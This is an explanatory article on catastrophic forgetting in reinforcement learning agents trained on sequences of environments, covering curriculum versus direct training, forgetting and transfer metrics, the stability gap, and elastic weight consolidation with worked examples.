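# Catastrophic forgetting in reinforcement learning agents trained on a sequence of environments, and when a curriculum does worse than direct training

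## Training an agent in one environment and in a sequence

Catastrophic forgetting is a large, rapid loss of performance on an earlier task caused by training on a later one. Psychologists first described it around 1990 in small neural networks that learned lists of facts. It also occurs in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. Engineers often train agents on a curriculum, a chosen sequence of environments that usually runs from easy to hard, to try to improve performance in the hardest one, the target environment. Some agents lose what they could do in the early environments, and some end up worse at the target than an agent trained there from the start.

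### The loop of state, action and reward

An environment, also called a "task" here, is a world with its own states, actions, dynamics and reward. In the standard account, from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent and its environment interact in discrete time steps. At each step, the agent observes a state and takes an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and a new state.

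Grid worlds are the usual teaching example. *Gridworld*, an online version of one from the textbook, has a five-by-five board. The agent moves north, south, east or west, loses a point for walking into the edge, and earns 10 points for leaving one special square and 5 for leaving another. A simpler example uses a board of the same size, with the agent starting in the bottom-left corner and the exit in the bottom-right. Reaching the exit earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one attempt). Every other move earns 0, and a move into an edge leaves the agent where it was. The state is a picture of the whole board with the agent on it.

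The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight east gets its reward on the fourth move, for a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73. An agent that arrives on the twelfth move gets 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; in modern systems it is usually a neural network. The value function gives the expected return from a state under a given policy, and the action value gives the expected return from taking a particular action there and then following the policy. If the agent plays perfectly after its first move, going east from the start has an action value of 0.73, and going north has an action value of 0.59 because the detour adds two moves.

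Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy network directly to maximise the average return over the episodes that the policy produces. *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives this average as J(φ) = E[R(τ)], where φ is the network's weights, τ is an episode and R(τ) is its return. The simplest version plays a batch of episodes and estimates the gradient as the average of R(τ) · Σ ∇log π(a|s), where the sum runs over the actions in the episode. This makes every action in an episode more likely, in proportion to the episode's return. Practical versions first subtract an estimate of the value from the return, so that only actions that did better than expected become more likely. If no episode in the batch reaches the exit, every return is 0 and the simple version learns nothing.

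Value-based methods learn action values, written Q(s, a), and pick the action with the highest value. After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward plus the value of the best next action, discounted by γ. On the small board, the first success changes only the estimate for the square beside the exit. When the agent later reaches that square from the one before it, the earlier square's estimate takes on part of the new value. In this way the estimates spread backwards towards the start.

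### What becomes of the data

The two families also tend to use experience differently, which matters once the environment changes. *Combining Off and On-Policy Training in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines learning as on-policy when the policy that gathers the data is the one being trained, and off-policy when the two differ.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, is on-policy. It collects a batch of moves with the current policy, updates the policy in several passes over the batch, then discards the batch and collects another. It discards old batches because the gradient in the formula above is an average over the current policy's episodes, and episodes from a much older policy would give the wrong average.

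The deep Q-network (DQN) and soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy alongside its action values, are off-policy. Each trains on random samples from a replay buffer, which stores the agent's past moves in the form (state, action, reward, next state). Q-learning can do this because its update needs only those four items. The "best next action" in the formula is the best by current estimates, whatever the agent did next. SARSA, a close relative, uses the next action the agent took, so Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists SARSA as on-policy and Q-learning as off-policy. *Flow-Based Policy for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the data in a buffer as coming from a mixture of the policies the agent has had so far.

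Suppose an agent moves permanently to a new room. If it uses PPO, its next batch contains no data from the old room. If it is off-policy and has a full buffer of one million moves that drops the oldest first, half the buffer is still old-room data after 500,000 moves in the new room, and none is after a million. Unless the experimenter empties the buffer at the switch, the off-policy agent keeps rehearsing the old room for a while, even if nobody planned it.

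### Three schedules for the same three rooms

This example adds two rooms to the empty one. In the second, a wall fills the middle column except for its top square, so the agent has to go up, across and down, twelve moves in all. The third room, which is the target, has the same wall, but a locked door closes the gap and the key lies on the square just east of the start. The best route still takes twelve moves, but an agent that goes straight up the left edge, which works well in the second room, misses the key and cannot open the door.

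With a budget of three million moves, an engineer could spend them in any of these ways:

| Schedule | First million moves | Second million | Third million | Moves in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | Locked door | Locked door | Locked door | 3 million |
| Sequential training | Empty room | Wall | Locked door | 1 million |
| Mixed training | All three, drawn at random | All three, drawn at random | All three, drawn at random | About 1 million |

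Direct training uses only the target environment. Sequential training takes one environment at a time and never returns to an earlier one. Mixed training samples from all the environments throughout. The sequential and mixed agents get about the same amount of practice in each environment, so they differ mainly in the order of that practice. The direct agent gets three times as much practice in the target environment as either of them. Anyone who claims that a curriculum saves effort has to count the two million moves the agent made in the other environments.

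A single network could in principle play all three rooms perfectly, because the picture shows the wall, the door and the key, so the rooms themselves don't force the agent to forget. Mixed training rewards the agent for playing all three well. In the last third of sequential training, no reward depends on the empty room, and the agent might learn to go up, across and down in every room. It would still reach the exit of the empty room, but its return there would fall from 0.73 to 0.31.

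A curriculum can keep some of the easier rooms in training as it adds harder ones, so it need not be strictly sequential. Past work suggests that whether it keeps them matters a good deal.

### Networks that lost their sums

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported the best-known early case of catastrophic forgetting in 1989. French (1999) gives the figures in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the first decade of work. A standard network first trained on the 17 "ones" addition facts, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it answered them all correctly. It then trained on the 17 "twos" facts alone. Within one to five learning trials, its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none right. People also forget old word pairs when they study new ones that conflict with them, but they forget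 gradually. When the same kind of network trained on old and new items together, it learned both without trouble.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that studied items one after another. These networks also often got worse at telling studied items from new ones as they learned more. The usual test in these experiments may overstate the loss, because it counted an answer as forgotten once any output strayed too far from its target. Other researchers retrained such networks and found that many recovered the old answers very quickly, which suggests that a good part of the knowledge had survived. According to French, later work showed that some of the forgetting was more thorough.

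French also describes an experiment with rats that comes close to the three schedules above. The rats learned to press a lever for food that came after a fixed delay. One group learned a 40-second delay, then an 8-second delay, then the 40-second delay again, and they relearned the 40-second delay no faster than they had learned the 8-second one. Rats that had first learned both delays together could later switch between them rapidly, even after a long stretch with only one. The evidence is small, and French offers only as a reasonable interpretation that the new learning completely overwrote the old, but it suggests that sequential and mixed training can have different lasting effects in animals too.

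A learner has to be plastic enough to take in new things and stable enough not to lose the old ones. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, traces the term for this problem, "stability-plasticity dilemma", to his own 1980 paper. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, contrast catastrophic forgetting with loss of plasticity, in which accumulated changes from earlier learning make an agent steadily worse at learning anything more. They add that no general solution has emerged for agents that must keep learning. Size alone has not removed the problem, and *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the human ability to learn one thing after another.

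### Starting small

Curriculum learning developed separately, from the observation that a network can sometimes learn a task better by starting with a simpler version of it. In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) trained a network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language with relative clauses, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network failed when it was trained on the full language from the outset, but succeeded when Elman split the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences each. The first phase had only simple sentences, the second had 7,500 simple and 2,500 complex ones, and the share of complex sentences kept rising until the fifth had only complex ones. The network also succeeded with the full language from the outset when Elman limited its memory, wiping it every three or four words at first and less often later.

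Elman himself pointed to problems where a network has to "start big", because a small subset of the data leads it to a wrong generalisation it cannot escape. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut then trained similar networks on similar languages. They reported in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (1997) that starting with simple inputs was unnecessary and that holding back the complex ones often hindered learning.

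Bengio, Louradour and colleagues named the approach and formally defined it in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). In one of their experiments, networks learned to classify images of rectangles, ellipses and triangles. Some networks trained first on an easy set of only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched to the full set. The lowest error came from spending half of the 256 permitted passes on the easy set. Networks that trained only on the full set did worse, as did networks that trained on both sets mixed together. Bengio and colleagues included the mixed training to rule out the possibility that the curriculum helped only by supplying more examples.

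Their definition of a curriculum is stricter than the everyday one. Each example z has a weight W(z) between 0 and 1, which sets how often it appears in training relative to its frequency in the target data. As training proceeds, the variety of examples must grow, and no weight can decrease before all of them reach 1 at the end. An easy example can become a smaller share of the training data as harder ones come in, but the curriculum never drops it.

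The shapes experiment switches abruptly from the easy set to the full set, but the full set still exercises what the easy set taught, because a square is a rectangle and a circle is an ellipse. Similarly, every complex sentence in Elman's last phase still has a main clause whose subject and verb must agree. By contrast, an agent training in the room with the locked door never sees an empty room, and a curriculum that moves through the three rooms one at a time stops training on the first as soon as the second begins. Staged curricula in reinforcement learning are thus the same kind of task sequence that made McCloskey and Cohen's network forget, when it was trained on the ones addition facts and then on the twos.

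Curricula are also popular, because an agent that starts in the locked-door room sees no reward until it happens to pick up the key, pass the door and reach the exit in a single episode. Sullivan (2025), in *Applying Policy Gradient Methods to Open-Ended Domains*, describes curricula as a core part of nearly every success of reinforcement learning on hard problems, but notes that there is little basic research on how they work. Not all of Sullivan's examples are sequential, however. The curriculum for OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, slowly added game mechanics and widened the range of configurations. GT Sophy, which beat professional players at the racing game Gran Turismo, trained on a hand-made distribution of scenarios. Neither description fits training in one environment after another without returning to earlier ones, so these successes are weak evidence for strictly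 sequential training.

### Two questions that come apart

At the end of a curriculum, we can test whether an agent has kept its old skills and whether it is better at the target environment than if it had spent its whole training budget there. Answering one of these questions does not answer the other, though people often confuse them.

The agent that now takes the long way round the empty room has forgotten something, but it may still be as good at the locked-door room as any agent given the same amount of training. Grossberg similarly argues that the brain should overwrite the motor settings that suited an infant's arm, because an adult has no use for them. Conversely, an agent may still play the first two rooms perfectly at the end of training and yet do worse at the target than an agent trained only there. It may have had a third as much practice at the target, or a million moves in the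 second room may have left it with a habit of going up the left edge, past the key. Forgetting matters for a household robot, which still has to cross empty rooms after it learns to unlock doors, but not for a game-playing agent that faces only the final level.

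## Measuring forgetting, transfer and the gain from a curriculum

One table of test scores can show what an agent has retained from its earlier environments, but judging the curriculum also requires scores from agents that were trained differently.

### The performance matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed testing a model on every task each time it finishes training on one. The scores fill a performance matrix, in which R(i, j) is the score on environment j after training stage i. Here is an invented example, where a score is the share of test episodes in which the agent succeeds:

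| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| After stage 2 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| After stage 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The diagonal gives the score on each environment just after the agent trained there. Backward transfer is the average change from those scores to the ones in the last row, leaving out the final environment. For T environments:

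BWT = 1/(T − 1) · Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], summed over i = 1 to T − 1

In the example, this is [(0.10 − 0.90) + (0.50 − 0.85)] / 2 = −0.575. A large negative value means catastrophic forgetting. Many papers flip the sign and would report forgetting of 0.575.

Forward transfer, in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's version, compares the agent's score on an environment just before it trains there with b(i), the score of an untrained agent:

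FWT = 1/(T − 1) · Σ [R(i − 1, i) − b(i)], summed over i = 2 to T

If an untrained agent scores 0.05 everywhere, forward transfer is [(0.20 − 0.05) + (0.10 − 0.05)] / 2 = 0.10.

Neither average shows which stage caused the forgetting. *CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2022), a set of benchmarks for reinforcement learning on task sequences, computes the differences one stage at a time and divides each by the agent's best score in the same environment. By that measure, the agent lost 56% of its best score in environment 1 during stage 2 and another 33% during stage 3.

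The amount of forgetting measured also depends on the score used. The agent that now takes a longer route through the empty room still reaches the goal, so its return has fallen but its success rate has not changed.

"Forward transfer" has at least two other meanings in this literature. *Continual World* (2021), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, compares whole learning curves:

FT = (AUC − AUC_b) / (1 − AUC_b)

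Forward transfer can be measured as (AUC − AUC_b) / (1 − AUC_b), where AUC is the agent's average success rate over its million steps of training in an environment, and AUC_b is the same average for an agent that started there from scratch. If the fresh agent averages 0.40 and the experienced one 0.55, forward transfer is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. According to *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the common benchmark suites use this definition. *Building a Subspace of Policies for Scalable Continual Learning* (2022) instead subtracts the fresh agent's score at the end of training from the experienced agent's. A negative difference is called negative transfer, and it means that earlier training left the agent worse off than a fresh agent given the same amount of training in that environment.

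These definitions can easily give opposite signs. An agent might fail every episode when it first enters the locked-door room and still learn it faster than a fresh agent, because it can already get round the wall. Powers and colleagues use a version of the before-training measure, mainly because training fresh agents for comparison would roughly double the computation.

### What can pass for forgetting

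An agent can't forget an environment it never learned. If it scores 0.10 right after training on that environment and 0.10 at the end of the sequence, its backward transfer is zero, meaning no measured forgetting. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's tests on 20 tasks of rotated handwritten digits, separate small networks, one per task, forgot nothing but had an average accuracy of only 0.56, compared with 0.83 for a single network trained on all the tasks shuffled together.

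The reverse also happens. When a single network went through each task's data five times instead of once, its backward transfer dropped from −0.08 to −0.40. Part of this drop came from better initial learning, since the published figures imply that the network's average accuracy just after training on each task rose from about 0.61 to 0.81. But the extra passes also did harm, lowering its final accuracy from 0.53 to 0.43. The diagonal is therefore worth reporting next to any forgetting score. Powers and colleagues make the related point that forgetting and transfer scores mean less when returns are low, as in their household tasks, where agents mostly learned little after the first task.

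Noise can also cause false alarms. With 20 test episodes and a true success rate of 0.85, the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.08. A fall to 0.75 could easily be chance, but a fall to 0.50 probably isn't. The problem is worse for measures that use the agent's best score so far as the baseline. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) defines two such measures for language models. Attained gain is the rise from the starting score to the best score so far on each problem, and unrecovered loss is the drop from that best score to the current one, both averaged over problems. The change in the average score is attained gain minus unrecovered loss. One model, trained on maths solutions in the order that a reinforcement learning run had produced them, had an attained gain of 15.6 points and an unrecovered loss of 7.9, so its average rose by 7.7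 points even though it got worse at some problems.

This is a useful correction to looking only at averages, but the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so some apparent losses may be due to chance. *Agentic-OPD* (2026), which evaluated 100 checkpoints of a search agent, guards against this by counting a question as once learned only if several checkpoints solved it.

### The stability gap

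In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) used the term "stability gap" for a sharp drop in performance on old tasks at the start of a new one, followed by at least partial recovery. They found it in image classifiers that kept training on stored examples of old tasks. On a sequence of 20 tasks, the final average accuracy was 32.9%, but the lowest accuracy on each earlier task averaged 0.5% when they tested after every update. When they tested every 1,000 updates, that average was 3.6%, and testing only at the end of each task missed the drops entirely.

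Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in agents. They took two simple balancing problems and made three versions of each by applying a different rotation to the four numbers that describe the state. They added the versions to training one at a time and gave each an equal share of every update, so the agents never stopped practising the old versions. They used DQN, two forms of SAC and DDPG, another off-policy method, with 50 seeds (separate runs with different starting random numbers). With all four algorithms, performance on an earlier version fell sharply after at least one addition and then partly or fully recovered.

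For the two forms of SAC, Pusch and colleagues also tested weights on the straight line between the weights at the start and end of a stage. Agents with these weights scored well on the first version all along the line, so a path without the dip existed, but training did not follow it. Pusch and colleagues did not test an on-policy method such as PPO.

Performance can therefore still collapse temporarily when a curriculum adds a harder environment, even if it keeps the easier ones. A test soon after the switch would overstate the lasting loss. The temporary collapse itself matters for a robot that has to keep working while it learns, and *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) suggests that avoiding it may also be more efficient than relearning what was lost.

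### Skills that come back quickly

A model can also score poorly on knowledge that its weights still retain. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a language model on two sets of invented biographies, then on new ones whose answers overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those facts, and then slowly declined. Testing the model only during the collapse would have suggested that the facts were gone.

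The usual way to check is to retrain the model on the old task and see whether it learns faster than it would from nothing, a difference called savings. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) tested this with invented facts in a small language model. Restoring a partly forgotten fact took about 18% fewer updates than teaching one the model had never seen. The measured low point also depended on the timing of the tests. Widely spaced tests put it at step 250 of the later training, while closer ones found a much deeper low around step 100.

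Savings can also grow with repetition. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), a network forgot less of each image task each time it retrained on that task. The first two tasks interfered with each other far more than later ones did, so experiments with only two environments may exaggerate forgetting. These results all come from image classifiers and language models, and it's less clear how large savings are for agents that must gather their own data again.

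### Four measures that rank the same networks differently

Retention and relearning are both reasonable measures of forgetting, but they needn't agree. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, compared them with two others:

- Retention is the score on an old task after the network has mastered a new one.
- Relearning compares the number of steps the network needs to master a task the first time and the second time.
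- Activation overlap measures how far two inputs use the same hidden units. It is the average over hidden units of g(a) · g(b), where g(a) is a unit's activation on input a.
- Pairwise interference is the change in error on input a after one update made for input b, or J(θ′; a) − J(θ; a), where θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the update. A positive value means that learning about b made the network worse at a.

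Ashley and colleagues trained small networks with four common optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. In one test, a network learned to tell apart two handwritten digits, then two others, then the first pair again. In two more, it predicted how many steps remained in a control problem while a fixed policy chose the actions. The problems were Mountain Car, where a car rocks its way up a hill, and Acrobot, where a double pendulum swings itself up. These had no separate tasks to forget and relearn, so only overlap and interference applied. Each result averages 500 seeds, and 1 marks the least forgetting:

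| Test and measure | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, retention | 2 | 3= | 1 | 3= |
| Digits, relearning | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Digits, overlap | 1= | 1= | 3 | 4 |
| Digits, interference | 1 | 3= | 2 | 3= |
| Mountain Car, overlap | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Mountain Car, interference | 4 | 1= | 3 | 1= |
| Acrobot, overlap | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Acrobot, interference | 2 | 1 | 3= | 3= |

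SGD looks best on most of the digit measures and worst on interference in Mountain Car. In Acrobot, momentum ranks last on one measure and first on another. A researcher who used only one row could have recommended any of the four optimisers, depending on which one they chose.

Optimisers that retain almost nothing can still differ widely in how long they take to relearn a task. On a similar test with pictures of clothes, retention was below 0.001 for every optimiser, but SGD took 1.3 times as long to relearn the first task as it had taken to learn it, and Adam took about 2.6 times as long. No optimiser had any savings on this test, whereas on the digits SGD relearned in half the original time.

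Ashley and colleagues recommend reporting at least retention and relearning, with pairwise interference as a fallback. This seems sensible for curricula too. Retention matters more if the agent must use an old skill without warning, and relearning if it can practise first. Ashley and colleagues left open how to measure forgetting when an agent chooses its own actions, because they kept the policy fixed in both of their control problems.

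### Three ways for a curriculum to underperform

None of these measures says whether the curriculum was a good idea. "The curriculum underperforms" can mean three different things, and each needs its own comparison agent. Suppose that the agent in the first table spent one million moves on each stage, and that the other agents scored as follows:

| Claim | Comparison agent | Its score | Curriculum agent |
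|---|---|---|---|
| Worse on the target | Direct training, 3 million moves | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Worse on each earlier environment | A specialist in each, 1 million moves | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.10 and 0.50 |
| Worse on average over all three | Mixed training, 3 million moves | 0.72 | 0.43 |

This curriculum underperforms in every sense, but the causes differ. Forgetting alone does not explain the score of 0.70 on the target, because an agent with zero backward transfer could get the same score.

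The shortfall against a specialist is what the agent never learned plus what it learned and then forgot. In environment 2 the shortfall is 0.40. The agent peaked at 0.85, which is 0.05 below the specialist, and then forgot 0.35. In environment 1 the whole shortfall is forgetting, because the agent was itself a specialist after stage 1.

The average depends on how much each environment counts. If the mixed agent's 0.72 comes from scores of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60, the mixed agent does worse than the curriculum agent on the target. With the two earlier environments weighted equally, the curriculum agent would have the higher average once the target made up more than about 83% of the agent's work.

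### Equal practice and equal budgets

The direct agent trained for three million moves in the target, while the curriculum agent trained for two million in easier environments and then one million in the target. Suppose the direct agent scored 0.55 after its first million moves, 0.70 after its second and 0.78 after its third. The curriculum agent's final score of 0.70 is higher than the direct agent's score after equal practice in the target (0.55), but lower than its score after the same total number of moves (0.78). The two million moves in the easier environments raised the score by 0.15, but two million more moves in the target raised it by 0.23.

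The results for learning speed are mixed in the same way. The curriculum agent reached 0.70 after one million moves in the target, half as many as the direct agent needed, but it had made three million moves in all.

Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, call these two ways of counting weak and strong transfer. Weak transfer leaves out the training in earlier environments, and strong transfer includes it. Weak transfer is a reasonable measure if the earlier environments take little time or effort to run, for example if they are simulated and the target is a real robot. If all the environments take about the same time and effort, it overstates the curriculum's benefit. Narvekar and colleagues add that designing the curriculum also takes effort, and that most studies leave this out because it's hard to measure.

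*Curriculum Learning with GNN-based Reinforcement Learning for Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) compares direct training with a curriculum that uses the same total number of steps. One agent trains for 30 million steps on scheduling problems of the target size, and the other trains for 10 million steps on each of three sizes, ending with the target. The paper also records training time, which is useful because a step in a small problem may take less computation than one in a large problem.

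Many reported gains don't meet this standard. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) compared training schedules for language models on logic tasks and found that, with the total budget fixed, uniform mixing was a stronger default than staged curricula. It also lists three recent methods whose reported gains over unscheduled training were measured without a fixed total budget. Those methods may well help, but the published comparisons can't separate the effect of training order from that of training amount.

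### Seeds and tuning

A comparison between two single runs is inconclusive even when their training budgets are equal. *Learning to Fly* (2026) trained a drone to track a target by camera, using direct PPO and three curricula with equal budgets and five seeds each. The curriculum with the highest task success had a successful-step rate of 0.38, against 0.28 for direct training. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.13 and 0.20, so the difference is slightly smaller than its standard error, and the evidence that the curriculum improved success is weak. Direct training also kept the target closest to the centre of the image, so the choice of measure could change which method looks better.

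Large differences between seeds are common when rewards are hard to find, because some runs reach their first success by chance much earlier than others. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the start of learning and the final performance on its target tasks varied substantially between seeds. More test episodes don't reduce this variation, because they only make each run's score more precise.

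Tuning can bias the comparison further. A curriculum has extra settings, such as the number of stages and when to switch, and trying more combinations of them makes a high score by chance more likely. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of ten equally good agents will on average score about 0.15 above their mean. An engineer who tries ten curricula once each and compares the best with one direct run could therefore measure a sizeable gain even if the curricula are no better than direct training.

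The remedy is to give both schedules the same tuning effort and then run the chosen settings on new seeds. Pusch and colleagues tuned on 10 seeds and reported results from 50 others. Using identical settings for both schedules is simpler but can be unfair, because a learning rate that suits one may not suit the other.

Meinert and colleagues also object to tuning on the complete sequence when an agent must learn throughout a single lifetime, because the tuning uses information about the future that the agent could not have. This matters less for a curriculum in simulation, where the engineer can restart as often as needed, but the moves used in failed attempts should still count toward the budget.

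## How learning a new task damages an old one

A network that learns several tasks usually stores them all in the same weights. When it trains on a new task, each update changes those weights to lower the new task's loss (the measure of error that training reduces), regardless of the effect on the old task. How much the old skill suffers depends largely on how closely the two tasks' gradients point in the same direction.

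### The effect of one update

Let θ be the network's weights, and let L_A and L_B be its losses on an old task A and a new task B. A gradient step on B with learning rate η gives the new weights θ′ = θ − η∇L_B(θ). For a small step, the loss on A changes by approximately

L_A(θ′) − L_A(θ) ≈ −η ∇L_A(θ) · ∇L_B(θ)

The step on B also improves A if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so that their inner product is positive, and makes A worse if the inner product is negative. If the gradients are at right angles, a small step leaves A almost unchanged. The left-hand side is the pairwise interference that Ashley and colleagues measured, with whole tasks in place of single inputs. For a policy-gradient agent, the loss is minus the average return.

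This formula seems to predict no forgetting in a network that has fully mastered A, because ∇L_A is then zero. For the very first step on B, that is nearly right. But as training on B carries the weights away from A's optimum θ*, the gradient of L_A grows, and the total damage becomes roughly

½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_A at θ*. The damage grows with the square of the distance moved. It is worst in directions where A's loss curves steeply, and close to zero in directions where A's loss is flat.

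### Two tasks and two weights

The smallest useful example is a model with two weights that outputs w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has half the squared error as its loss. Task A has the single input (1, 0) with target 1, and task B has the single input (0.6, 0.8) with target −1. Starting from zero, the model trains on each task until it gets that task right:

| Stage | Weights | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target −1) |
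|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| After B | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | −1 |
| After A again | (1, −1.28) | 1 | −0.42 |
| After B again | (0.65, −1.74) | 0.65 | −1 |

The gradient for an input is the error multiplied by the input, so training on B can only move the weights along the line of B's input, (0.6, 0.8). After the model has learned A, its output on B is 0.6, which is 1.6 too high. Because B's input has length 1, correcting the error changes the weights by −1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.96, −1.28). A's input is (1, 0), so only the first component of that change affects the model's output on A, which falls from 1 to 0.04.

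A's output changes by −0.6 × 1.6 = −0.96, where 0.6 is the overlap between the two inputs (their inner product) and 1.6 is the error on B. There would have been no forgetting if the inputs had been at right angles, or if the model's output for B had already been correct.

The model had enough capacity for both tasks, since the weights (1, −2) give the correct output on both inputs. Training on B did not reach these weights because every point on a line of weights solves B, and gradient descent stops at the point on that line nearest to where it started, (0.04, −1.28).

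Alternating between the tasks converges to the joint solution. The error on A after successive rounds of training on B is 0.96, 0.35 and 0.12. Each value is 0.36 times the one before, and this factor is the square of the overlap. With an overlap of 0.9, the factor would be 0.81, and the same reduction in error would take nearly five times as many rounds.

### A spring on every weight

When A's data is no longer available, a natural idea is to replace A's loss with an approximation. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, did this with a method they named elastic weight consolidation (EWC). The ideal would be to minimise L_A + L_B. Near the old optimum, L_A is approximately a constant plus the quadratic term above, but H has an entry for every pair of weights, which means a trillion entries for a network with a million weights.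 EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight, and minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

The formula acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back to its old value. Fᵢ sets the spring's stiffness, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the formula from Bayes' rule. They treated what the network learned from A as the prior for B, and approximated that prior with a bell curve centred on the old weights.

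For Fᵢ they used the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²]

The inputs x are drawn from A, and the outputs y from the network's own predicted distribution. Fᵢ is large if a small change in weight i would noticeably change the network's predictions on A. It matches the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, but it takes little compute because it needs only first derivatives.

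To apply this to the two-weight model, treat its output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. The Fisher matrix for A is then the input multiplied by its own transpose, and its diagonal is (1, 0). The first weight gets a spring and the second is free to move. The EWC loss is

½(0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ + 1)² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)²

and it reaches zero at exactly one point, (1, −2), for any positive λ. EWC finds the solution that plain training missed.

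### The same problem, rotated

This success depends on a lucky choice of axes. Rotating both inputs by 45 degrees turns A into (0.71, 0.71) and B into (−0.14, 0.99). The overlap is still 0.6, and plain training forgets as much as before, but A now uses both weights equally. Its full Fisher matrix has 0.5 in all four places, which correctly shows that only the sum of the two weights matters. The diagonal alone is (0.5, 0.5), so the penalty is the same for both weights and resists changes of a given size equally in every direction.

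No value of λ fixes this. With λ = 2, the model outputs 0.52 on A and −0.2 on B, both of which are wrong. A smaller λ lets the model forget A again, and a larger one keeps it from learning B. With the full matrix in the penalty, the model can still solve both tasks.

*Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that a change of parameters turns the Fisher matrix F into JᵀFJ, where J holds the derivatives of the old parameters with respect to the new ones. The change therefore preserves the information in the full matrix but not in its diagonal. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports that rescaling a network's layers without changing its outputs still changes a common estimate of the diagonal. It points to estimators such as K-FAC, which also capture how weights in a layer act together.

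Real networks seem to fall between the two cases. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, then on the same digits with the pixels shuffled in one fixed way, then in another. Equal springs on all the weights reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly, as in the rotated example. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and retained the old ones, so the diagonal must have captured much of what mattered for the old tasks.

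Results on Atari games were weaker. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained DQN agents on sets of ten games, with repeat visits to each game, and scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. Without elastic weight consolidation (EWC), an agent's total score across the ten games stayed below 1. With EWC, the agents learned to play several games but scored less than ten separate DQNs would have.

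Kirkpatrick and colleagues then looked for the reason by adding noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise that mostly avoided weights with high Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the Fisher values were informative. But noise confined to weights with a Fisher value of zero, which should have been harmless, did as much damage as the noise that mostly avoided high values. This may be because the Fisher information describes only small changes around the old weights, and the noise went beyond them. The missing off-diagonal terms probably aren't the cause, because a weight with a zero on the diagonal of a Fisher matrix also has zeros in the rest of its row.

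### Computing the Fisher information

The result also depends on how the Fisher information is calculated. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared several versions that researchers use without always saying which. Many programs use the "empirical" Fisher, which takes the correct label for y instead of averaging over the network's own predictions. The two-weight model fits A perfectly, so its gradient at the correct answer is zero. With the empirical Fisher, every Fᵢ would therefore be zero, and no spring would hold either weight near its old value.

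Networks rarely fit their data that perfectly, and the practical difference is much smaller. On a sequence of five image tasks made from the CIFAR-10 photo collection, van de Ven measured these final accuracies, averaged over 30 runs:

| Version | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| No EWC | 69.5% | 627 s |
| Exact Fisher, all old images | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact Fisher, 500 old images | 84.6% | 668 s |
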